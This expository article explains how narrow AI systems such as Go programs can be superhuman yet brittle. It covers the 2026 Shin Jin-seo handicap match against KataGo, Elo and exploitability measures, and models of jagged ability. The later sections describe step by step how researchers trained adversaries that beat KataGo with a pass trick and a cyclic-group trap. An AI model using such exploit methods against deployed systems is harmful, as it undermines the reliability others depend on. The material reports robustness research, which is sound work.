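# Narrow Superhuman Performance in AI: Brittleness, Bias and What They Show About Generalisation

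## What it means to be superhuman in one domain

A narrow system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system built or trained for one domain, such as playing Go, reading chest X-rays or executing share orders. Some narrow systems do their one task better than any person alive. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, researchers reported in 2015 that software had overtaken people at naming the objects in photographs, and a Go program beat one of the strongest professionals in 2016. Several narrow systems have also failed unexpectedly, sometimes on cases that a beginner would have handled. The same system can be superhuman and still fail in this way, partly because of how such systems learn and partly because of what people mean by "superhuman".

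### How such a system learns and plays

Most narrow systems of the last decade learn from training data, a large set of examples meant to represent the cases the system will later handle. For a program that reads X-rays, the examples are images with a diagnosis attached. The part that learns is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts each value slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times, and the network can learn to recognise an enlarged heart without a programmer describing what one looks like.

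In Go, two players take turns putting black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The network in a modern Go program takes a position and estimates the chance of winning. It also gives each legal move a probability, which is roughly how promising the move looks. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu first released in 2019, also estimates the final margin in points.

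The network's first estimate is only a starting point, because the program then searches. It follows possible continuations down a branching tree, scores the positions it reaches, and passes the scores back up. Each position examined this way counts as one visit. At every branch, a program of this family follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average score from earlier visits to the move, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that look promising but have hardly been tried. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. A single visit gives the network's first guess, while thousands of visits correct many of its mistakes, so any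 claim about a program's strength should include the number of visits. Under this formula, a move with a very small P may get hardly any visits, however good it is.

In self-play, the program generates its training data by playing against copies of itself, at first more or less at random. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimated chance of winning gets closer to the actual outcome of each game, and its move probabilities get closer to the moves that the search preferred. Since the network with search plays better than the network alone, the network always has a somewhat stronger player to copy, and the next round of search starts from a better network. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without human games and beat the previous year's version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. KataGo's training continues on computers that volunteers lend to the project.

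Players and programs alike get Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts a score. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected score of A per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 200 points predicts about 76% and a lead of 400 about 91%. The ratings come from results: a player who scores more than the formula predicted goes up, and one who scores less goes down. An Elo rating is therefore a kind of average over the opponents that a player has happened to meet, squeezed into one number.

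### A measure, a baseline and conditions

A system is superhuman if it does better than the best human experts on a stated measure, under stated conditions. The measure might be games won, profit per trade or the share of images labelled correctly, and a system can beat experts on one measure but not another. The human baseline might be a world champion, a panel of specialists or two graduate students. The conditions include the time each side has, the hardware, the number of search visits and the kinds of cases that come up.

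In the most demanding sense of "superhuman", a system makes decisions that lead to better results than the best human expert's would from the same position. Go and chess programs are superhuman in this sense, which is easy to check because games have winners.

A system may instead be superhuman in speed. Trading programs react to a price change in a small fraction of a second, faster than any human trader can, but the decision itself may be one that any competent trader would make given a minute. Speed is very valuable in some settings, but it is not evidence of better judgement, and a fast system can repeat a bad decision many times before anyone notices.

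The remaining sense is making fewer errors than people on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. This is the usual claim for systems that classify images. Unlike games, these benchmarks rely on answer keys written mostly by people, so a "superhuman" score means that the software agreed with the key more often than the human test-takers did. The score is informative only to the extent that the key is right and the test-takers were good.

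Whichever sense of "superhuman" applies, the bar is set by human ability and may not be very high. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that humans as a species play chess badly, and that programming a computer to play much better than Carlsen is no longer difficult. Beating the best human therefore shows how a system compares with people, but not how far it is from perfect play.

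Goldfeder and colleagues also explain why narrow systems tend to exceed human performance by such a wide margin. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning algorithm is best on every problem. An algorithm does better on one class of problems by building in assumptions that suit that class. With limited computing power, a system devoted to one task will usually do better at it than a system of the same size that must also handle unrelated tasks. This argument is persuasive for Go or chess, but it does not imply that a specialised system will perform well on cases outside its target, including cases that people would see as the same kind of problem.

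### Three famous claims

On 11 May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It relied mainly on search, at around 200 million positions a second, and on a scoring formula that engineers and chess masters had largely tuned by hand. The match had a clear measure and a clear human baseline, but it was thin evidence that computers had surpassed humans at chess, because Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, the margin was only one point over six games, and IBM declined a rematch. The long run of stronger chess programs that followed made the claim secure.

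The 2015 claim of superhuman image classification had much weaker support. In the ImageNet benchmark, a system must name the main object in each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, and its answer counts as correct if the right name is among its five guesses. Early that year, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94%. The human error rate used for comparison was 5.1%, and newspapers announced that computers now saw better than people.

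The organisers of the ImageNet competition recruited very few annotators and published detailed results for two of them. The 5.1% error rate came from one, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more. The other practised less, labelled 258 images and got 12% wrong. Even for the better annotator, a sample of 1,500 images leaves a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, several times the 0.16 points that separated him from the software. He was also not an expert in the categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and much of the human error came from not knowing the breeds or from overlooking a name on the list. The same network might have done worse than a kennel judge on the dogs and an ornithologist on the birds. Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that a better score on this dataset did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.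 The result supports the claim that the software made about as few errors as one well-practised researcher on this test, but it does not meet the definition of superhuman because it lacks the baseline needed for that comparison.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, faced a much harder test in Seoul in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one on even terms. In the game it lost, its play deteriorated sharply after a single unexpected move. A stronger version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none in 2017. The measure was winning, the baseline was the best human players, and the conditions were those of ordinary professional play. For the next nine years, no professional of that rank played a formal match against a top program.

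### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He lost the first on 17 July, then won the second on 19 July and the third on 21 July. The terms of the match resolve most of the doubt his win seems to raise about whether KataGo is superhuman or whether the definition of superhuman is sound.

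Shin had a two-stone handicap, so each game began with two of his black stones on the board before KataGo made its first move. According to the Guangzhou daily 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, followed by a countdown of 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during Shin's turns. The third game lasted 221 moves, according to 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), so KataGo had less than 40 minutes of computing time in total. It ran on a machine that a serious hobbyist could own, with four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), published after the opening game.

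Estimates of what a two-stone handicap is worth nearly agree, though they use different units. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *go lives*, calls it a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. 羊城晚报 puts it at about 17 points, and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Korean agency Yonhap, gives 18.5. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In an even game in Korea, White receives 6.5 points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. If that compensation is fair, having the move in the opening is worth about 6.5 points, and missing a turn sets a player back about 13, since the player goes from 6.5 ahead to 6.5 behind. Two stones give Black the usual first move and one more, which is worth 6.5 plus 13, or 19.5 points.

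Black starts with a substantial lead at this level. 观察者网 puts Black's chance of winning from the starting position at 99%. A Go program's estimate of this kind applies, in effect, to a game in which both sides play at the program's own level, so a second KataGo playing Black would almost never lose. The best human player in the world lost one game in three from the same position, despite having many times the thinking time.

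The games fit this picture. In the first, KataGo answered with an opening move that Shin had not foreseen, and he told 羊城晚报 that it made all his preparation worthless. He made no outright mistake in the opening, but he slowly lost his lead. Then his slightly wrong push at move 90 gave KataGo its chance. Shin had to try to kill a white group in the centre, failed, and lost a large group of his own. The defeat was not narrow, since the rules allowed a player to resign only when at least 30 points behind or after losing such a group.

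Shin changed his approach for the second game, choosing a long, well-studied corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked until the middle game, when by his own account he thought for a while that he was losing. He played the endgame accurately and won by 4.5 points. The third game was quieter still. Both sides built territory, and Shin launched one attack at move 80, turned the result into solid points and won by 11.5.

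Subtracting the winning margin from the handicap gives a rough idea of how much ground KataGo made up each time.

| Game | Result | Points KataGo made up, if two stones are worth 17 to 18.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | More than the whole handicap |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 12.5 to 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 5.5 to 7 |

KataGo outplayed Shin in all three games, but two of them ended before it had made up the difference. The website Live in the Future does the same subtraction in *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* and interprets the falling numbers as a sign that the gap shrinks when the human stops fighting. That may be right, and Shin plainly intended to avoid fights. But a player who is ahead often gives up a point or two for safety, so final margins are an imprecise measure of the gap, and three games are too few to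 establish a trend, as the site concedes.

Headlines about the match mostly left out its terms. 서울신문 used the words "human triumph" in its title, and PC Gamer ran *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* on 5 September. The match does not show that the best human is now stronger than the best program, though anyone who saw only those headlines would think so. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course from a Go teaching site, explains that humans cannot compete on even terms and that the stones and extra time were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances. With such chances, 2–1 to either side was the most likely score, and it cannot show which side is stronger. Shin himself told a Busan newspaper reporter that he did not think he had won, that an even game was still too hard, and that he had chosen the two-stone terms (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를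 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*).

The match gives some evidence of the size of KataGo's lead, and the result was a surprise. 羊城晚报 reported that in practice games Shin had beaten KataGo only with three stones, never with two. According to 观察者网, Yonhap described a general expectation that even one win would be a success. Two wins suggest that KataGo's lead over this player, on this hardware and at 20 seconds a move, is somewhere near two stones, and it is very unlikely to be as large as four. Three games give only a loose bound, because even if Shin's chance of winning each game were one in four, he would win at least two of the three about 16% of the time.

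KataGo's ratings can't be compared with Shin's, because KataGo's come from games among its own networks and Shin's from games against people. A handicap game at least compares the two directly. The human baseline has also changed. In 2026 it is a player who trained with the help of AI and is stronger than the one AlphaGo faced. Shin is said to spend more than ten hours a day studying with AI, and 羊城晚报 reports that 37.5% of his moves match the program's suggestions, against an average of 28.5%.

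None of the three games revealed a blind spot, meaning a kind of position that KataGo misjudges badly and a weaker player would get right. Shin started with a large lead, kept the board simple and finished with part of the lead intact. Live in the Future quotes him as telling the Korea Economic Daily about one possible weakness, which is that KataGo, when behind, will not gamble on unlikely moves to turn a game around. If so, the reason is probably that KataGo learned through self-play, mostly against an equal opponent who would refute a trap that might work on a tired human. Chess programmers have already trained networks specially for handicap games, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games while starting a knight down. A version of KataGo trained in a similar way might well have won in Seoul. The program missed some chances to recover because its training did not match the games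 it had to play, but its judgement of the positions themselves seems to have been sound.

Amateurs have beaten KataGo on even terms by steering games into a pattern that it misreads. The world's top-ranked player, with a two-stone handicap and five hours, did not do this. KataGo's results against professionals did not reveal the weakness because ordinary opponents almost never produce the pattern. Match scores, Elo ratings and benchmark error rates measure how a system performs on the cases it usually meets, not how badly it can do on others while its average stays superhuman.

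## Brittleness, and why a high average hides it

A system is brittle if its performance drops a lot after a change that should matter little to someone competent in the task. Suppose a program reads chest X-rays as well as a panel of radiologists, but misreads an image once someone shifts it a centimetre to the left. The program is brittle, because the shift wouldn't matter to a radiologist. If the image were so blurred that the radiologists also disagreed about it, the mistake would be one that every expert makes on hard cases. KataGo's two losses in Seoul were not signs of brittleness either, because a two-stone handicap matters to anyone who can play Go.

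A single failure can also come from random noise or general weakness. Some programs choose partly at random, and a failure caused by an unlucky choice usually disappears when the program runs again on the same input. A brittle failure recurs, and similar inputs often trigger it too. A weak system fails on ordinary cases as well, so its weakness shows in its average score.

### Average loss, worst-case loss and exploitability

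Let L(f, x) be the loss of system f on case x, for instance 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The average loss over a distribution D is

average loss = E[L(f, x)], with x drawn from D

In words, take cases as often as they turn up in D and average the losses. Benchmark error rates estimate this quantity. The worst-case loss is

worst-case loss = max L(f, x), over all x in S

where S is the set of cases that count. Frequencies have dropped out of this formula, so a case that turns up once in a billion weighs as much as a common one. The result depends heavily on S. If S includes images of pure static, every X-ray program has a terrible worst case and the number is useless. To measure brittleness, S should contain cases that a competent person would handle, such as every readable image shifted by up to a centimetre.

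In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent helps decide which cases come up. Let v* be the value of the game, the result that a player can guarantee with perfect play, and let v(π, σ) be the expected result of strategy π against opponent σ. Then

exploitability of π = v* − min v(π, σ), over all opponents σ

The opponent that achieves the minimum is the best response to π. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero. Researchers usually average exploitability over the two seats, since moving first may be an advantage.

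Even against an excellent opponent, a program's match results can badly understate how exploitable it is. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained a program on Leduc poker, a game small enough for a computer to work out the best response exactly. The program lost 0.72 chips a game to a nearly perfect player. The best response would have won about 2.4 chips a game, slightly more than the best response to a player who acts at random would win. The nearly perfect player won only 30% of what was available because it played safely and did not adapt to its opponent's mistakes. Tests against a fixed set of opponents have a similar problem. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but can still be exploited themselves.

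Go has around 10^170 positions, so nobody can compute a best response to a Go program. Timbers and colleagues instead train an opponent against the fixed program and record how much it wins. This gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, which is how much a best response would win, since a better opponent might win more. In a poker game where the exact exploitability was known, their trained opponent found 99% of it for a player who acts at random, but only 69% for a player who always calls. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a program has no flaw.

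Exploitability is also a crude measure in games without chance or hidden information. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because each loses every game to an opponent using the best strategy against it. They suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

### One bad position in 10,000

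Suppose a Go program makes a fatal mistake in one of every 10,000 positions that come up in ordinary games, and that it plays about 100 moves a game. The chance that it meets at least one such position in a game is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100, or about 1%. If it would otherwise beat strong opponents 90% of the time, these mistakes lower its win rate to 89.1%. That is a drop of about 17 Elo points, and it would take thousands of games to detect.

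Now suppose an opponent learns what the bad positions look like and can reach one in 80% of its games, but is otherwise so weak that it loses all the rest. The program replies to every position as before, but it meets the bad ones more often, so its win rate drops from 89% to 20%. The figure of one in 10,000 came from games in which both sides played normally, so it does not measure how hard the positions are to reach on purpose. The opponent chooses half the moves, and the program's search will not avoid a position that its network wrongly scores as a win.

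The same flaw can also cause losses when a position that triggers it turns up by chance. A test on 1,000 ordinary positions would miss the flaw about 90% of the time, but a million games would produce roughly 10,000 encounters with it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same problem in language models, which may give only safe answers in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, and extrapolate from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts are less useful if the new queries are of a different kind.

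A change in the environment can make bad cases more common without anyone intending it. If a new opening became popular and made the bad positions ten times as frequent, the program would encounter one in about 9.5% of games and its win rate would fall to 81%. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use.

An opponent who targets a program's weak spot does the most damage, and real programs with high ratings have proved vulnerable to such opponents. *VGC-Bench* (2025) is a test bed for competitive Pokémon, a battle game in which both players choose their moves at the same time. Its developers trained a new program against the highest-rated one in each of four settings. After 3 million training steps, the new programs won almost every game. The project's best program had won matches against a player who qualified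 for the world championships, though strong human players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. None of these programs was superhuman, and some of their weakness may have been predictability, which is a disadvantage when both players move at once.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the limits of ratings

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock loses every round to one who always shows paper. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0 and always showing rock has an exploitability of 1. Choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. But a player who does this only breaks even on average against constant rock, so a strategy can be impossible to exploit and still be poor at exploiting weak play.

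Suppose one player always shows rock, one paper and one scissors. Paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper, a pattern called non-transitivity. If everyone plays everyone else equally often, each player wins half the time and all three get the same Elo rating. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, the ratings then predict a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, although the true chance is always 100% or 0%. More games would not help, because a single number per player cannot represent who beats whom. The ratings also depend on who enters. If a second rock player joins, paper wins two-thirds of its games and scissors one-third.

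Balduzzi and colleagues give the exact condition under which Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities. Write p_AB for the probability that A beats B. For every three players, it must be true that

log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

Elo ratings require odds to multiply along a chain. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9-to-1 favourite over C and win 90% of the time. This condition can fail even without an obvious cycle, as *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows with players who may use only rock and scissors. If a tie counts as half a win, constant rock scores 75% against an even mix of the two, and the even mix scores 75% against constant scissors. Multiplying those odds implies that constant rock should beat constant scissors 90% of the time, but it wins every time.

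Cycles also occur among Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for two variants of AlphaGo and for Zen, an older program. The value variant relied on its estimates of the chance of winning, and the policy variant on its move probabilities.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first-named | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% |
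| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended rating, which gives each player two extra numbers to capture cycles, predicted the right one in all three.

Researchers disagree about how much non-transitivity matters in practice. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are largely transitive, and that Elo's main fault is assuming that differences in skill can be added together. If so, ratings are still a reasonable guide to who will win the next tournament. But they can't predict how a program will do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Even a better rating formula wouldn't fix this, because the record contains no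 games against that opponent until it plays.

Non-transitivity also helps test whether an attack has found a specific weakness or produced a stronger player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat a fixed version of KataGo. If someone found a more efficient way to train a stronger Go player, that player would beat KataGo too, but the researchers would hesitate to call this an attack. They therefore look for a third player who loses to KataGo and beats the adversary. In their experiments a human amateur did both, which showed that the adversary had found a specific weakness in KataGo and was not a better player overall.

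### Three notions of robustness

Exploitability cannot distinguish a top player with a flaw from a beginner, so researchers need other measures. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues propose human robustness, training-compute robustness and inference-compute robustness.

A Go program is human-robust if no opponent can lead it into a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. Tseng and colleagues define this by imagining an all-knowing observer who can hand any decision to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the moment because nobody could be expected to guess when a superhuman program is about to blunder. The word "consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes cases such as a beginner who wastes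 moves capturing stones that are already lost and happens to remove the ones an attacker needed. The definition also has to specify the environment, because a perverse one can make any program fail. For example, even the best program would fail against an unbeatable opponent that resigned whenever a human took over.

Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that uses no more compute per move than the program and beats it at a chosen rate. Anyone who repeats the program's own training gets an equal opponent that wins half the time, so a 50% win rate never requires more compute than the program's training did. An attacker who can copy the network needs no training compute, so the measure is most informative about attackers who can query the program but not copy it. Experiments give only an upper limit on robustness, because an attack that needs less compute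 may always exist. When Tseng and colleagues attacked versions of KataGo that had already trained against earlier attacks, their successful adversaries needed between 5% and 26% of the victim's training compute.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more before each move. For comparison, researchers can match the program against a copy of itself whose search is fixed at a set number of visits. If the program needs far more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, searching longer is a poor way to fix the flaw.

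These measures can give different results. Tseng and colleagues found some attacks that took little compute to train and that an amateur could easily have countered, but that mostly stopped working once the victim searched more. Such a flaw matters much more on a phone than on a powerful machine, which can search more. Human robustness is the closest of the three to the definition of brittleness, since both compare the system with a competent person.

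### What makes a failure unanticipated

A failure is unanticipated when people who know a system's record would have expected it to succeed, usually because it had handled cases that looked similar to them. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that the type of failure matters as well as the rate. They asked leading language models from late 2025 to build a web app for practising simple chess endgames. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but the positions they put on it were often illegal. A novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging, but would have checked that the endgames worked. People judge software by which abilities occur together in humans, and that was misleading in this case.

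Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a mathematical account of such surprises. "Jagged" means that a system's ability is very uneven across tasks that look equally hard to people. In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer changes along the line like a Brownian motion, a random path on which distant points tend to differ more than near ones. The system knows the right answer at scattered points, which fall at random with an average density of λ. Between two known points it draws a straight line, which is the best guess available. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

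d(X − d) / X

This is zero at the known points, X/4 in the middle of the gap and X/6 on average. Users may know the system's overall score but cannot see where the gaps are.

The average gap has length 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the full model, only 37% of gaps are longer than average, but they contain 74% of the tasks. On a benchmark with one question per gap, the average error would be 1/(6λ), half the 1/(3λ) that users experience. A user who cannot see the gaps should rely on the system only if an average error of 1/(3λ) is acceptable, and an organisation that trusted the benchmark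 would adopt the system too early.

A larger system with more training has a higher λ in this model. Doubling λ halves the average error but leaves the unevenness unchanged. In the bridge example, the spans are now 1 and 4 metres long, and people still do 80% of their walking on the longer ones. This would explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

Gans derives these results from assumptions, without fitting them to measurements of a real system. The single dimension is probably the least worrying assumption, since he shows that random tasks still fall disproportionately in large gaps in higher dimensions. The even density is less realistic, because real training data leave whole regions thinly covered. The assumption of ideal guessing is harder to accept for narrow systems. In the model, error grows smoothly with distance from what the system has learned, so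 a good warning signal is possible in principle. A Go program that estimates a 99% chance of winning in a lost position provides no such warning.

The model also assumes that tasks arrive at random, so it leaves out opponents who choose them. An opponent who could see the gaps would choose the middle of the longest one. Among 10,000 gaps, the longest is typically almost ten times the average length, and the error at its centre is about seven times the error an ordinary user experiences. Doubling λ would halve both errors and leave the ratio between them almost unchanged.

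### An error that no opponent can force

Suppose a Go program badly misjudges a certain position, but no opponent can bring it about because the program always plays a different move earlier. No match will reveal the error, but it may still weaken the program's play, because search examines many positions that never reach the board. If the program scores a won position as lost, it will always avoid that position and may miss the only winning line. If other lines win just as surely, the error does no harm in play and does not make the program more exploitable.

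Whether such an error counts as brittleness depends on which cases S includes. Wang and colleagues object on these grounds to an experiment in which other researchers made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, so the altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could make it resign. The objection holds for matches, but people also use Go programs to review games between humans, where the positions don't depend on what the program would have played. For that use, S has to include any position two people might reach, and a program is brittle if it misjudges a position that an amateur would read correctly, even if no opponent could exploit the mistake.

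## Go programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs' tricks

The Go program KataGo is the best-documented case of a superhuman but brittle system. In 2022 researchers trained a small program to look for mistakes in KataGo's play. It found one that amateurs can provoke and that someone who had played Go for a few months might have avoided.

### Capture, life and the end of a game

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

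A group is alive, or safe, if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

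A superko rule prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier board position. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go that requires no such agreement. Nearly every stone left on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

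### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

The researchers froze the strongest well-tested KataGo network of mid-2022 so that it could not learn from its defeats. On the board, their adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. It could also feed positions to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary had its own network and search, and learned in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than copies of itself. It trained only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its network was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40.

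In ordinary search, a Go program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. When the adversary searched, it instead drew KataGo's moves at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave. For its own moves, it used the usual search formula but left KataGo's turns out of the visit counts. A high average score therefore meant that a move worked well against KataGo in particular, even if any competent player would have refuted it.

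This is an exact model of a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. Wang and colleagues also tried running the victim's full search at each of its turns. That was more accurate but multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they mostly used the first method, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

An untrained network would lose almost every game to a top program, so the researchers started the adversary against early versions of KataGo, which the project publishes. They moved to a stronger version once the adversary was winning more than half its games. When it could beat the final network without search, they increased KataGo's visits in stages up to 131,072. For most of this phase, they waited until the adversary was winning 75% of its games before each increase.

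### The pass attack

The first adversary took about 20 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor) to train, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Without search, KataGo plays at roughly the level of a weak professional, and the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against it in that setting.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, inside what looked like KataGo's territory. KataGo estimated that it was far ahead and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The scattered stones counted as alive, so the large area around them belonged to nobody, and the adversary's corner was enough to win. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

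Human players would have removed the scattered stones and given KataGo an easy win, so some people suspected that KataGo was following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its settings for human-style play, and that it had trained on the rules used in these games. The error was therefore real but narrow, since it shows little about how well KataGo reads a fight. The adversary also stopped winning once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move.

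The researchers wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has any legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched program won all 1,000 test games against the adversary. But the patch caused a small problem, because in some standoffs whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is the right choice.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

Training a second adversary against the patched KataGo produced a much more serious attack. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary, playing White, opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10.

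At move 20 White began building a small square of stones in one quarter of the board, a group that a strong player would have judged dead. White's other stones stayed near the edges and left the centre to Black. As Black surrounded the square, the black stones around it joined into a ring. From move 74, White spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from the outside.

The ring now had white stones on both sides and was running short of liberties. Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved it with a straightforward move and would then have won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. After move 189 the ring could not escape, and its loss decided the game, although play went on for another 109 moves.

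In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at better than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Tseng and colleagues explain that humans avoid this loss by capturing the weak group inside the ring before the opponent can capture the ring. An amateur can do this virtually every time.

The adversary was a weak Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the researchers, himself a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White.

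Partway through training, the adversary had used a different trick, surrounding a large group with many single stones in atari. This worked well against strong KataGo networks without search, but it became less successful against a very early network. The early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some happened to save the group.

### How far search helps

The researchers tested the attack against far more search than anyone normally uses.

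| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way. It is still a remarkable result for a novice-level player. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman somewhere above 128 visits, and 10 million visits would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

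Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, a figure Tseng and colleagues later revised to 10%. The adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo, but each game took a lot of compute because the victim searched so much. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

To examine the effect of search, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But the adversary had adapted to stronger opponents by setting slower traps. When KataGo had few visits, the adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to save it. When KataGo had 10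 million visits, the average was 8.4. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions that it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Other programs and human attackers

Go programs had known weaknesses before this. One is the ladder, a chase that runs diagonally across the board for dozens of moves and whose outcome depends on stones at the far end. Beginners learn it early, but networks misjudge it so often that KataGo has a separate hand-written routine for it. Another is a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, which KataGo plays correctly because its developer, David Wu, added positions from it to the training by hand.

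Timbers and colleagues had also trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. The opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. It is uncertain whether the copy was superhuman, as KataGo clearly is at 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues' estimates of the copy's strength range from about 300th in the world to slightly stronger than Lee Sedol.

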